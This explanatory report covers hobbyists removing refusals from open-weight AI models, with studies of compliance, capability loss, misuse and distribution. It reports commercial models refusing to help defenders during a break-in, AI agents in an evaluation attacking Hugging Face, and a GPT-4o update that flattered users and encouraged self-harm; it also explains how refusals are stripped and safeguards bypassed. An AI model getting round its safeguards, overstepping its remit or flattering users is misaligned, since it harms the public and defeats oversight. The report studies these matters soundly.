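# Norms for hobbyists who change the behavior of open-weight AI models

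## Open-weight models, refusals and the hobbyists who change them

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others publish such models, usually after training them to decline requests that the developer considers harmful. Hobbyists have been removing these refusals since at least early 2024 and sharing the modified models, which now number in the thousands. Free tools that appeared in late 2025 let people with little technical skill do the same. These hobbyists have no employer to supervise them or professional body that can expel them, so the norms, tool settings and community institutions that ought to apply to them are largely unsettled. Two older hobbies, amateur radio and do-it-yourself (DIY) biology, have faced the comparable problem of amateurs working at home with equipment that can affect other people.

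### Weights, and running a model at home

A language model contains a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with a piece of text. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR compared them to the knobs and dials in a machine. The finished weights cost almost nothing to copy, but finding good values for them is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

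Developers of open-weight models post the weights for download, while developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and take users' requests over the internet. Most open-weight developers withhold the training data and training code, so the common label "open source" is usually inaccurate. Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) in 2025, according to figures in the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open weight models*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over open-weight ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

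Some open-weight models can run on a home computer. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. The larger has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller has about 21 billion and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks a model further but makes it somewhat less accurate. Users typically get models from a host, a site such as Hugging Face that offers them for download. A local runner, a program such as Ollama, fetches the model and runs it on the user's machine. After that the model needs no internet connection.

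This arrangement takes two powers away from the developer. The first is the ability to see how people use the model. Requests to a closed model pass through the company's servers, where it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off, but requests to a local model never reach the developer. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

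The other power is recall, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss, because people were running their own copies and downloading the larger version from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI had acknowledged at the release that an attacker could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or "to revoke access". A host can still delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real obstacle for many casual wrongdoers, though not for determined ones.

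The same two facts explain much of what people like about these models. A clinic can keep patient notes on its own machine. A group with little money can adapt a model to a minority language, and a company's sudden changes won't break a workflow built on a downloaded model. But once the weights are released, people the developer has never met make most decisions about how the model behaves.

### Refusal and caution

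Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge. Later stages, called post-training, shape how it answers. In one common method, people judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used post-training to teach gpt-oss to refuse certain requests, including those for illicit advice.

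AI models are trained to refuse some requests. For example, a chatbot asked how to make explosives from household items will reply that it cannot help. Models still answer some harmful requests, and users complain that they also refuse innocent ones.

A model can be cautious without refusing. Suppose a person types that they have been depressed for four months, have no energy and are barely getting through work, and asks what to do. A cautious model answers the question, perhaps suggesting kinds of therapy, and adds that they should see a doctor. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models almost exactly this message, along with 18 other cases. They wrote each case three ways, as if from a clinician, a worried relative or the person concerned. Many models gave the clinician something like a colleague's opinion and gave the other two simpler, more hedged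 advice. The researchers also recorded two forms of caution, whether each answer recommended seeing a professional and whether it carried a disclaimer.

OpenAI makes the same distinction in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The February edition named categories of instruction that call for "refusal or extra caution" (OpenAI, 2025). By October, OpenAI (2025) had changed the phrase to "refusal or safe completion". Both editions also list expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, so admitting doubt is also a form of caution.

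A reply can include a warning and still be unsafe. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) describes tests with questions about eating disorders in which some replies first recommended a specialist and then gave dietary advice that was often unsafe. Such replies were uncommon, but anyone who judges a model by whether it prints a disclaimer could mistake them for safe ones.

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that declining because an answer would be unsafe and declining because the model cannot answer reliably are distinct but linked behaviors. When they weakened a model's readiness to admit that it could not answer, it also began answering harmful requests that it would otherwise have declined. Their main experiment did not test the reverse, so it does not settle the question that matters most to a hobbyist who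 wants to remove only the safety refusals, which is whether removing them also makes the model less ready to admit when it cannot answer.

Refusal is easy to remove. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced it to a small, removable part of a model's internals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, though *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) points to several components. Removing refusal used to require knowledge of those internals, but tools released since November 2025 automate it. The number of people publishing altered models has grown by more than half, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

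Hobbyists call a model with its refusals removed "uncensored" or, for one method, "abliterated". "Refusal-removed" is plainer and doesn't suggest that a censor was at work. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a request cleverly worded to get an unaltered model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. A provider may be able to patch its model against a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) points out that the change to a refusal-removed model is permanent and that anyone can pass the altered copy on.

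### Who the hobbyists are and what they want

Only some people who run models at home change them. A maker alters a model's behavior and publishes the result. A redistributor repackages a maker's model, usually compressing it so that it runs on ordinary computers. Far more people just download what these two groups provide.

The best account of their reasons comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines, including casual users, enthusiasts and industry practitioners. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 730,000 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and a close reading of a sample of the busiest relevant threads.

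Members often mentioned control and privacy. They disliked companies changing a model without notice, and they disliked sending them personal data or code. One used a model in connection with therapy and needed patients' words to stay on the machine. Cost also mattered. One member estimated that a job of eight billion tokens (fragments of words) took $20 of electricity at home, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Others enjoyed experimenting, despite a steep learning curve and installation steps that one called "a usability nightmare".

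None of these reasons requires a model without refusals, because an unaltered model is just as private and just as cheap to run. Forum members also gave reasons for removing refusals. Some wrote horror stories or took part in erotic role-play, and found that ordinary models refused. Many resented the filters on principle and called them "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. The developer of one automated removal tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models that only the powerful can use would lock in their power.

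Other reasons come from security work and research, though professionals rather than hobbyists give many of them. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models without guardrails help catch criminals and study cyberattacks. A terrorism researcher said that police might use one to simulate an attack. Outside researchers also need models they can take apart to find out how well safeguards hold.

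The applications people build offer a rough check on the motives they state. Of 1,643 public applications that 10a Labs found using or recommending models with refusals removed, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. Only 92 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, but someone writing horror at home doesn't need to publish an application, so this count is a poor measure of how common fiction is. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, a motive people don't volunteer in forum interviews or newspapers.

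The forum study's material ends in January 2025, before the automated tools, so it describes people who had put in the effort to learn how to modify models. Those who arrived later may want different things. Members in the sample saw little risk in free modification and argued that bad actors would always exist, whether or not models were available. People who think a hazard is small, or beyond anyone's control, have little reason to make rules about it for themselves.

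### Amateur radio and DIY biology

Amateur radio, or ham radio, is a technical hobby and a volunteer public service. Its operators talk to one another locally or across the world, build and test equipment, and carry messages when hurricanes or earthquakes knock out other channels. "Amateur" means unpaid rather than unskilled, since the rules forbid commercial use. *Polycentric Governance in the US Amateur-Radio Community* (Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues) counted 776,182 active US licences in 2022, equal to about 0.2% of the population. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, issues those licences to people who pass an exam, and the International Telecommunication Union coordinates the use of frequencies between countries. The American Radio Relay League (ARRL), which amateurs founded in 1914, is the hobby's main US association, and many local clubs affiliate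 with it.

DIY biology means biological experiments done outside universities and companies, at home or in shared community labs. It became a movement around 2008, once second-hand equipment and made-to-order DNA were cheap. Keulartz and van den Belt (2016), in *DIY-Bio*, describe Kay Aull, who set up a lab in her bedroom closet in 2009 for about $1,000. She distilled water with a rice cooker, bought a DNA-copying machine on eBay for $59, and tested herself for the hereditary disease her father had. In 2016 the movement's main association, DIYbio.org, listed 35 local groups in the United States and Canada, 26 in Europe and 11 elsewhere. Members range from beginners to trained scientists. No US agency examines or licenses them the way the FCC does radio amateurs, and general laws cover only some of their projects. When a group in California raised nearly $500,000 to make plants that glow in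 the dark, the organisers first concluded that the work would be legal if they inserted the genes with a gene gun instead of a bacterium. Environmental groups said this exploited a loophole.

DIY biologists are culturally closer to the people who alter AI models. They took their ethic of sharing, openness and free access to tools from computer hackers, but looked partly to amateur radio for their rules. DIYbio.org's *Safety* page listed ham radio first among amateur pursuits, such as astronomy and rocketry, in which newcomers would find "ethical codes, norms of practice, and shared resources", and said that amateur biologists were following the same path. DIYbio.org's own codes followed in 2011. When its network had some 2,000 people, the association wrote that it was founded partly to prepare good practice "in advance of widespread activity", whereas activity around refusal-removed models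 became widespread before such preparation.

### Norms, defaults, institutions and laws

Four kinds of rule can bear on a hobbyist, and they work by different means.

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people uphold through example, advice and disapproval. For example, radio amateurs have band plans, which suggest what each range of frequencies is for. An operator who ignores one breaks no regulation, but other operators may well object.

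A default is what a tool does when its user chooses nothing. It affects even people who have never heard of the rule behind it, but only until they change the setting. Home wireless equipment is stricter. Bustamante and colleagues note that users of the unlicensed bands need not learn the radio rules, because manufacturers build compliance into the equipment. Refusals in an open-weight model are weaker than this built-in compliance. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to follow its safety policies "by default" and accepted in the same sentence that others would make their own decisions. In this sense refusal is a default, and the new tools have made it easy to change.

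An institution is a standing body with members or staff, procedures and some continuing responsibility. The ARRL and community labs are examples. Institutions can write norms down, teach them and exclude people who flout them. A company that hosts models is both an institution and a gatekeeper, meaning a supplier or host that hobbyists depend on and that can refuse them. Its terms of service apply only on its own site, though they may feel like law to a maker who loses an account.

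A law is a rule that a public authority makes and can enforce with penalties. The main law for US radio amateurs is Part 97 of the federal communications rules, which governs who may transmit, at what power and with what content. Bustamante and colleagues compare it to a constitution, with clubs and customs operating within it. Volunteers help monitor the airwaves, but only the FCC has the legal authority to act on a violation.

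The same requirement can take any of these forms. For example, a model might carry a label stating that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Labeling would be a norm if makers did it because other makers expected it, and a default if a host's upload page filled in the label unless the maker deleted it. An association might also check for the label before listing a model, or a legislature might require it. The wording could be identical in every case, but the cases differ in who decided on the label and what happens to a maker who leaves it off.

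## What harm and what benefit have been observed

How strict these rules should be depends on what models do once their refusals are removed and on how people use them. The models' behavior is fairly well measured. They answer most harmful requests, and their answers stay coherent. There is much less evidence about the consequences, because outsiders cannot observe a model that runs on a private machine. Claims of harm and benefit therefore both rely on individual cases and on reasoning about what the models could do.

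### Answers to harmful requests

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports the widest test of altered models. Sokhansanj chose 20 from the 8,608 repositories he had catalogued on Hugging Face and added five unaltered models for comparison. The 20 covered the main model families and a range of sizes that run on high-end home hardware. He gave every model the same 50 prompts, which a language model had drafted and he had revised by hand. He avoided the standard safety tests because makers might have used them when altering their models. The prompts asked for things like election disinformation, phishing scripts and ways around regulations, nearly always directly and without tricks. GPT-5 graded the answers for whether the model had complied, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of the 300 answers he also graded.

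On average, the altered models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. In an earlier version of the paper, the figures were 74.1% and 18.8%. The difference was large for harmful instructions, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, and smallest for prompts that invited bias. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. One of the five unaltered models, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the prompts.

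An 80% compliance rate does not mean that 80% of the answers were dangerous. Some of the prompts tested rules particular to China or the European Union, including China's rules on social stability, and many people elsewhere would see no harm in answering them. The grading also covered only whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would have worked.

The organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested a narrower set of requests, all for help with terrorism, in the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. It framed each request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as if from a researcher. Each model got one attempt per request, with no follow-up questions. Two of the models were altered versions published by third parties on mainstream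 model sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The other models did not reliably refuse harmful requests. Across the whole pilot, 57% of answers were outright refusals, and about a third gave help toward a weapon or a mass-casualty attack beyond what an ordinary search would return. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning. When the stated reason for a request changed from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. The pilot included only two altered models, which is a small sample, but their scores fit Sokhansanj's results.

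How much a missing refusal matters depends on what the model can do. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Five months earlier Anthropic had restricted access to its own Claude Mythos Preview because that model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such attacks. In one test, models had to turn a known bug in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a complete attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). On 100 tasks that involved seizing control of other open-source software, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor,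 GLM-5.2, zero.

A researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. All of this took place in isolated test environments.

Z.ai had done little to prevent misuse of GLM-5.3. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's "brakes" at about $1,200. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells closed models and has an interest in this comparison. But a separate US government assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

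These results do not apply to the models that most hobbyists alter. Models in Sokhansanj's catalogue most often have about 8 billion weights, small enough to fit on a mid-range graphics card, while the largest open-weight models may still need rented computers. A smaller altered model will comply with a request for a browser attack, but there is little reason to expect the attack to work.

### Loss of ability and accuracy

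Altering a model only slightly damages its general competence. In Sokhansanj's tests, 0.6% of the altered models' responses were errors and another 2.6% were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, while the unaltered models had no such failures. He concluded that a maker can get a model to comply without making it less capable. He may be right, but these failure rates don't show whether the responses that made sense were correct.

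Multiple-choice tests are a better check on correctness. One refusal-removed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, downloaded about 216,000 times, scored 83.8% on MMLU, a broad exam in subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. The original scored 84.4%, a difference that could be noise. The drop was larger on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that have a popular but false answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% under one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% under another.

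This is one comparison of one model, and the maker describes the alteration as crude. In their study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues also saw TruthfulQA scores fall more than scores on other tests. If the pattern is general, it will affect people who never send a request the original would have refused. Someone who asks an altered model about a diet, for example, would be slightly more likely to get a popular myth in reply and would have no way of noticing.

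### Whether a model can lose refusals and keep its caution

A norm that asked makers to leave warnings and expressions of doubt in place would make sense only if they could remove refusals without removing those too. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with share prices in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). It compared a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba with refusal-removed copies, both by the same maker. Each week for 18 weeks, all four models predicted five times whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week, for a total of 21,600 predictions. Weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between a model and its copy reflects a leaning toward one answer rather than skill. The task gave the models nothing to refuse, and the original models never refused.

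The altered copies predicted rises more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and none of the models beat the market. The models also had to write a sentence arguing against each prediction. In those sentences, words for risk and doubt fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen, while concessions such as "although" became more common. Self-reported confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen.

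So removal can change behavior unrelated to refusal, at least in these two cases. The optimism result is firmer because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. He finalized the list of doubt words afterwards and calls the doubt finding exploratory. He had also discarded an earlier pilot that seemed to show a loss of expressed doubt in altered models, after finding that its two models had been compressed in different ways. Hobbyists often run compressed copies, so they may blame the maker for a change caused by the redistributor's compression.

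None of this measures whether an altered model still tells a worried person to see a doctor. Lim and colleagues found a link in the other direction, where a weaker readiness to admit ignorance led to weaker refusals. The two studies suggest that refusal and caution are partly linked, to a degree that probably varies with the model and the method. A direct and inexpensive test would be to run the cases from Flathers and colleagues' study on a model before and after its refusals are removed, and count the disclaimers and referrals.

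The usefulness of a warning that remains after a model is modified depends on the request. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, 15% of answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. Such a warning doesn't hinder someone who wants a weapon. Warnings are useful on questions about illness, money or law, where the person asking means no harm and may act on a bad answer.

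Altered models may also encourage dangerous plans. Samuel Hunter is a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. In the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, he described the "bubbly persona" of some altered models, which call a plan to make a bomb a great idea. He worried about the effect on a person with no other social connections. This is an expert's observation, not a measurement of how often the behavior occurs. Fafuła's finding supports it only weakly, since a leaning toward rising share prices is very different from praise for a bomb plan. Unaltered models can also be too encouraging. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew could still refuse requests. Models may behave this way because ordinary training makes them overly agreeable, which is hidden when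 a refusal ends the conversation.

### The record of misuse

Most published reports of misuse are anecdotes, and NPR collected several. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with altered models. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI for scam calls received a recommendation for a tool that automatically removes refusals. These accounts show interest, and in some cases use, but they do not establish that the answers were any good or that an attack or fraud followed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) adds a security consultant's report that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, though that model still had its refusals.

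A few measurements exist, but only of related things. *Malla* (2024) examined criminal services built on language models and identified eight models behind them. Two of the services used Pygmalion-13B, an unfiltered open model that anyone could download from Hugging Face. Others used older OpenAI models that the study also classed as uncensored, and these were better than the open ones at writing malicious code and phishing messages. The 10a Labs survey, which found that a quarter of the applications it covered were explicitly malicious, also counted software rather than victims. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots and attacks in which AI was used as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. That total covers AI tools of every kind.

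People misuse closed models as well. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It thinks the greatest risk is that attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage. No company can compile such a record for local models, so a short list of known cases is poor evidence that misuse is rare.

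The most serious claims of harm are inferred from what the models can do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that open-weight models will let attackers search secretly for unknown software flaws, and that adapted versions could sustain long romance and investment frauds with little human supervision. He draws on reports from CrowdStrike and Google of attackers using AI to write malware, but his claim about autonomous fraud is a forecast.

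Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued that such forecasts were so far not coming true. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote, there was little public evidence that much had changed. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures then became known as "Black October". On October 30 he mostly stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive change in software maintenance he now expected. He also pointed out that it takes much more than a flaw to harm someone. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to plant the page and get people to visit it.

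The best evidence about beginners comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This counts against the assumption that a model that doesn't refuse requests turns a beginner into a competent biologist.

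This result supports only limited conclusions. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, which is hard to convey in text, whereas in fraud or hacking the model's output can itself be the tool. Models have also improved, and a later one might work out why an experiment failed from a description that an earlier one could not have used. A null result can quickly go out of date. In the cyber tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, completed none of the control-seizing tasks, but by September its successor could complete a few of them.

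### Benefits, and the break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence of benefit is no better than the evidence of harm. NPR's interviewees named plausible professional uses, but these are hypothetical or self-reported. Private uses, such as writing fiction, are even harder to count.

Research offers firmer examples of benefit, if access to weights is distinguished from removal of refusals. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that some safety research, including some of its own work on model transparency, requires access to a model's weights. Examining a model's internals does not by itself require removing its refusals. Other studies do need altered copies. Fafuła needed them to measure the side effects of removal, and developers have to try removing their own safeguards to learn how well they resist removal. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to run this test before they publish weights,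 and to disclose the result. The test is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and it does not require publishing the altered model.

Capable models also help people who defend computer systems. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders. But the largest benefit on record came from a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. The organisations that received it from Anthropic used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

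The most telling case for fewer refusals is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the main host for open-weight models. AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the site. Commercial models refused to help the defenders, who used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Much of what a defender asks during an attack resembles what an attacker would ask, so the two can easily be confused if the request is the only evidence. In this case, the refusals hindered people who were repairing the damage.

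This episode gives less support to refusal-removed models than their supporters might claim. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had finished an assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8. It found that the model's own safeguards already allowed help with developing software exploits, so that work did not require an altered copy. The episode supports having an open-weight model ready before an emergency. It also supports commercial developers giving verified defenders a version that refuses less, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Neither measure requires a hobbyist to remove all of a model's refusals, including those unrelated to computer security.

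### Marginal risk: compared with what, and for whom?

Marginal risk is the harm a thing adds beyond what people could already do without it. For a model whose refusals have been removed, that depends on the alternative it is compared with. The developer of the removal tool whom NPR interviewed compared AI to a search engine, which implies that the altered model adds little to what is already online. Tech Against Terrorism tested that argument by running automated web searches equivalent to its prompts, gathering what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and grading the difference between that and the models' answers. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. One answer is a low threshold, but chatbots are evidently not equivalent to search engines. Most of those models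 were unaltered, so the finding concerns AI in general rather than altered models in particular.

A second alternative is to lie to an ordinary model. In the pilot, compliance was 42% when users claimed to be researchers, which suggests that a false reason often works, and a patient user can try several. Compliance was still much higher for the altered models, at 89% and 100%, and their users don't have to invent a story or risk losing an account.

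Removing refusals makes much less difference when an open-weight model hardly refuses anyway. GLM-5.2 already allowed help with exploits, and simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time. In such cases, the developer's decision is the one that matters. A hobbyist's change has a larger effect when the original model refuses well, as with the harmful instructions in Sokhansanj's tests, and it becomes dangerous when that model is also highly capable. This is a reason to ask more of people who alter the strongest models than of those who alter small ones.

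The answer also depends on the person. A skilled attacker can remove refusals alone or pay someone to do it, so a ready-made copy adds little. A person with bad intentions and no skill gains more from one, though the biology trial suggests that advice from a model that doesn't refuse is often not enough. For the lonely person Hunter had in mind, a search engine is the wrong comparison because a model may praise the person's plan, which search results don't do.

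A user who means no harm may download an altered model because it is popular. If the original would have answered all their questions, the alteration gives them no benefit to offset its side effects. If the TruthfulQA result holds more widely, the altered model is also a little more likely to repeat a common misconception.

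## How modified models travel from makers to users

An altered model often passes through several parties before anyone uses it. A maker publishes it, a redistributor compresses it, a host or local runner delivers it, and a programmer may build an application around it. Any rule for hobbyists has to bind someone in this chain, so it matters how many people work at each stage and what they control. 10a Labs, which published the most detailed study of the chain in September 2026, found that makers are numerous and scattered, while a handful of accounts produce most of the compressed copies.

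### How the study counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything posted by 15 prolific makers. The search returned 17,727 repositories, which are folders on the site that usually hold one model each. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful training datasets.

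Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 was wrong or how many altered models the search missed. Its figures show what people published as altered models, which may differ from how those models behave.

10a Labs searched for applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From 44,705 candidates, it kept 1,643 that use an altered model, recommend one or select one by default.

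### Makers and redistributors

The study found at least 1,055 makers. Most publish only occasionally, and 61% had published just one model. Twenty-two accounts produced 31% of the originals.

The model a maker posts can be awkward to run on a home computer. A model with 8 billion weights, the most common size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, takes up roughly 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A redistributor might shrink it to about 4 gigabytes by storing each weight in half a byte, and save it in a file that programs that run models locally can read. At least 4,609 of the 8,608 repositories in that study contained files in the most common format of this kind.

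10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of makers also redistribute, and 10a Labs found no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take what makers have posted publicly. The largest has automated much of the work and accepts requests from anyone in public discussions, of which there have been about 3,000 so far. A user who wants a smaller version of a newly altered model can ask there without the maker's involvement or knowledge.

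Information about a model tends to get lost as people modify and repackage it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the ancestry of 1.86 million models of every kind on Hugging Face. As people modified models, the documentation grew shorter and more often came from a template. Licences became looser, sometimes in conflict with the original developer's terms. 10a Labs could not identify the underlying model for 6% of the repositories it examined, and most of these were repackaged copies with missing descriptions. A maker who writes a careful warning about side effects therefore can't assume that users will see it.

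Companies use the same chain. One firm that sells access to AI models commissioned an altered model from a well-known maker. Redistributors then made 73 compressed copies of it, as they do with hobbyists' work.

### Growth after the automated tool

Makers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before one automated removal tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The tool accounted for none of the originals in October 2025 and for 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. Over the full period, the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

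Many of the newcomers published more than one model. Of the people who used the tool, 49% published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who retrained models by older methods. The real difference may be larger, because the tool's users had had much less time to publish a second model.

The tool does not explain the whole increase. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. If its share was similar throughout, makers using other methods were publishing about 155 models a month, still well above the old rate of 89. Other methods may have spread too, or some makers may have used the tool without mentioning it. The descriptions of 21% of all the originals do not indicate the method.

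### Local runners and applications

A local runner may offer a library of ready-to-run models, so its users don't have to search for a suitable file. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of altered models powers 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's inclusion in Ollama's library, which lets a programmer add it with one command. The selection of models in a local runner's library may therefore affect more people than most makers do.

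Programmers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began accelerating in mid-2025, months before the automated tool came out. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easily people can install a model than on how many altered models exist. The timing is consistent with that conclusion but is the only evidence for it. AI was also making all kinds of software quicker to write during those months.

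Some applications separate users even further from makers. The code of 110 of them refers to Telegram, where a person can talk to a modified model through a messaging bot without installing anything.

10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications, 411 in all, as explicitly malicious because it judged that they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or other content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed all the others as ambiguous, so none counted as harmless. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an earlier study by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), reported a much lower share. Two security professionals read the code and instructions of 229 GitHub applications that used altered models. They judged 14 of them, or 6%, malicious and most of the rest benign.

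The two figures measure different things. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, mostly sexual, whereas the 10a Labs category centres on crime. Hacking tools may also have multiplied between the two studies. But people checked only the lower figure, so 25% is best treated as a rough estimate. It is also a share of programs, many of which may have hardly any users. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or around seven each.

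### Why published counts differ

Published totals for altered models range from about 3,500 to nearly 12,000, mainly because some include compressed copies and others don't. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face up to July 2025, but 8,647 of them were compressed versions of others. The remaining 2,951 are not far from the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted eight months later. With compressed copies included, the 10a Labs total is 11,635.

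The agreement is partly luck, because the two studies searched in different ways. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 candidates and trained a classifier to identify altered models partly by the models and data they came from. It was likely to count any model that was derived from an altered model or trained on data with the refusals removed. This method can find altered models whose makers don't disclose the change, but it also included some models that never had refusals. The most downloaded entry on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a developer's own base model, released before any safety training.

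Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories, collected up to September 2025, also include copies. One of his search terms was "roleplay", which brings in models adapted for fiction that may still refuse other requests. News reports have counted models by label instead. In May 2026 NPR found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face under one label, up from about 600 in 2024. That label refers to one method of removing refusals, so the count leaves out models that makers altered by retraining. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 for July under three labels.

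The best available estimates, from 10a Labs, are that people had published about 3,500 separate alterations and about 12,000 downloadable versions by March 2026. Both are probably too low, since 10a Labs looked only at Hugging Face and public GitHub code. Neither measures how many people use the models.

Downloads are only a loose guide to use. By September 2025, the repositories in Sokhansanj's study had about 43 million recorded downloads in total. One popular unaltered Qwen model had 38 million, so altered models were a small part of what people were downloading. The total can't be converted into a number of users, because someone who changes computers may download the same model again and Hugging Face doesn't publish figures per person. It also leaves out 837 repositories that had no figures, and any copies that people pass on to friends.

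### The arithmetic of removal

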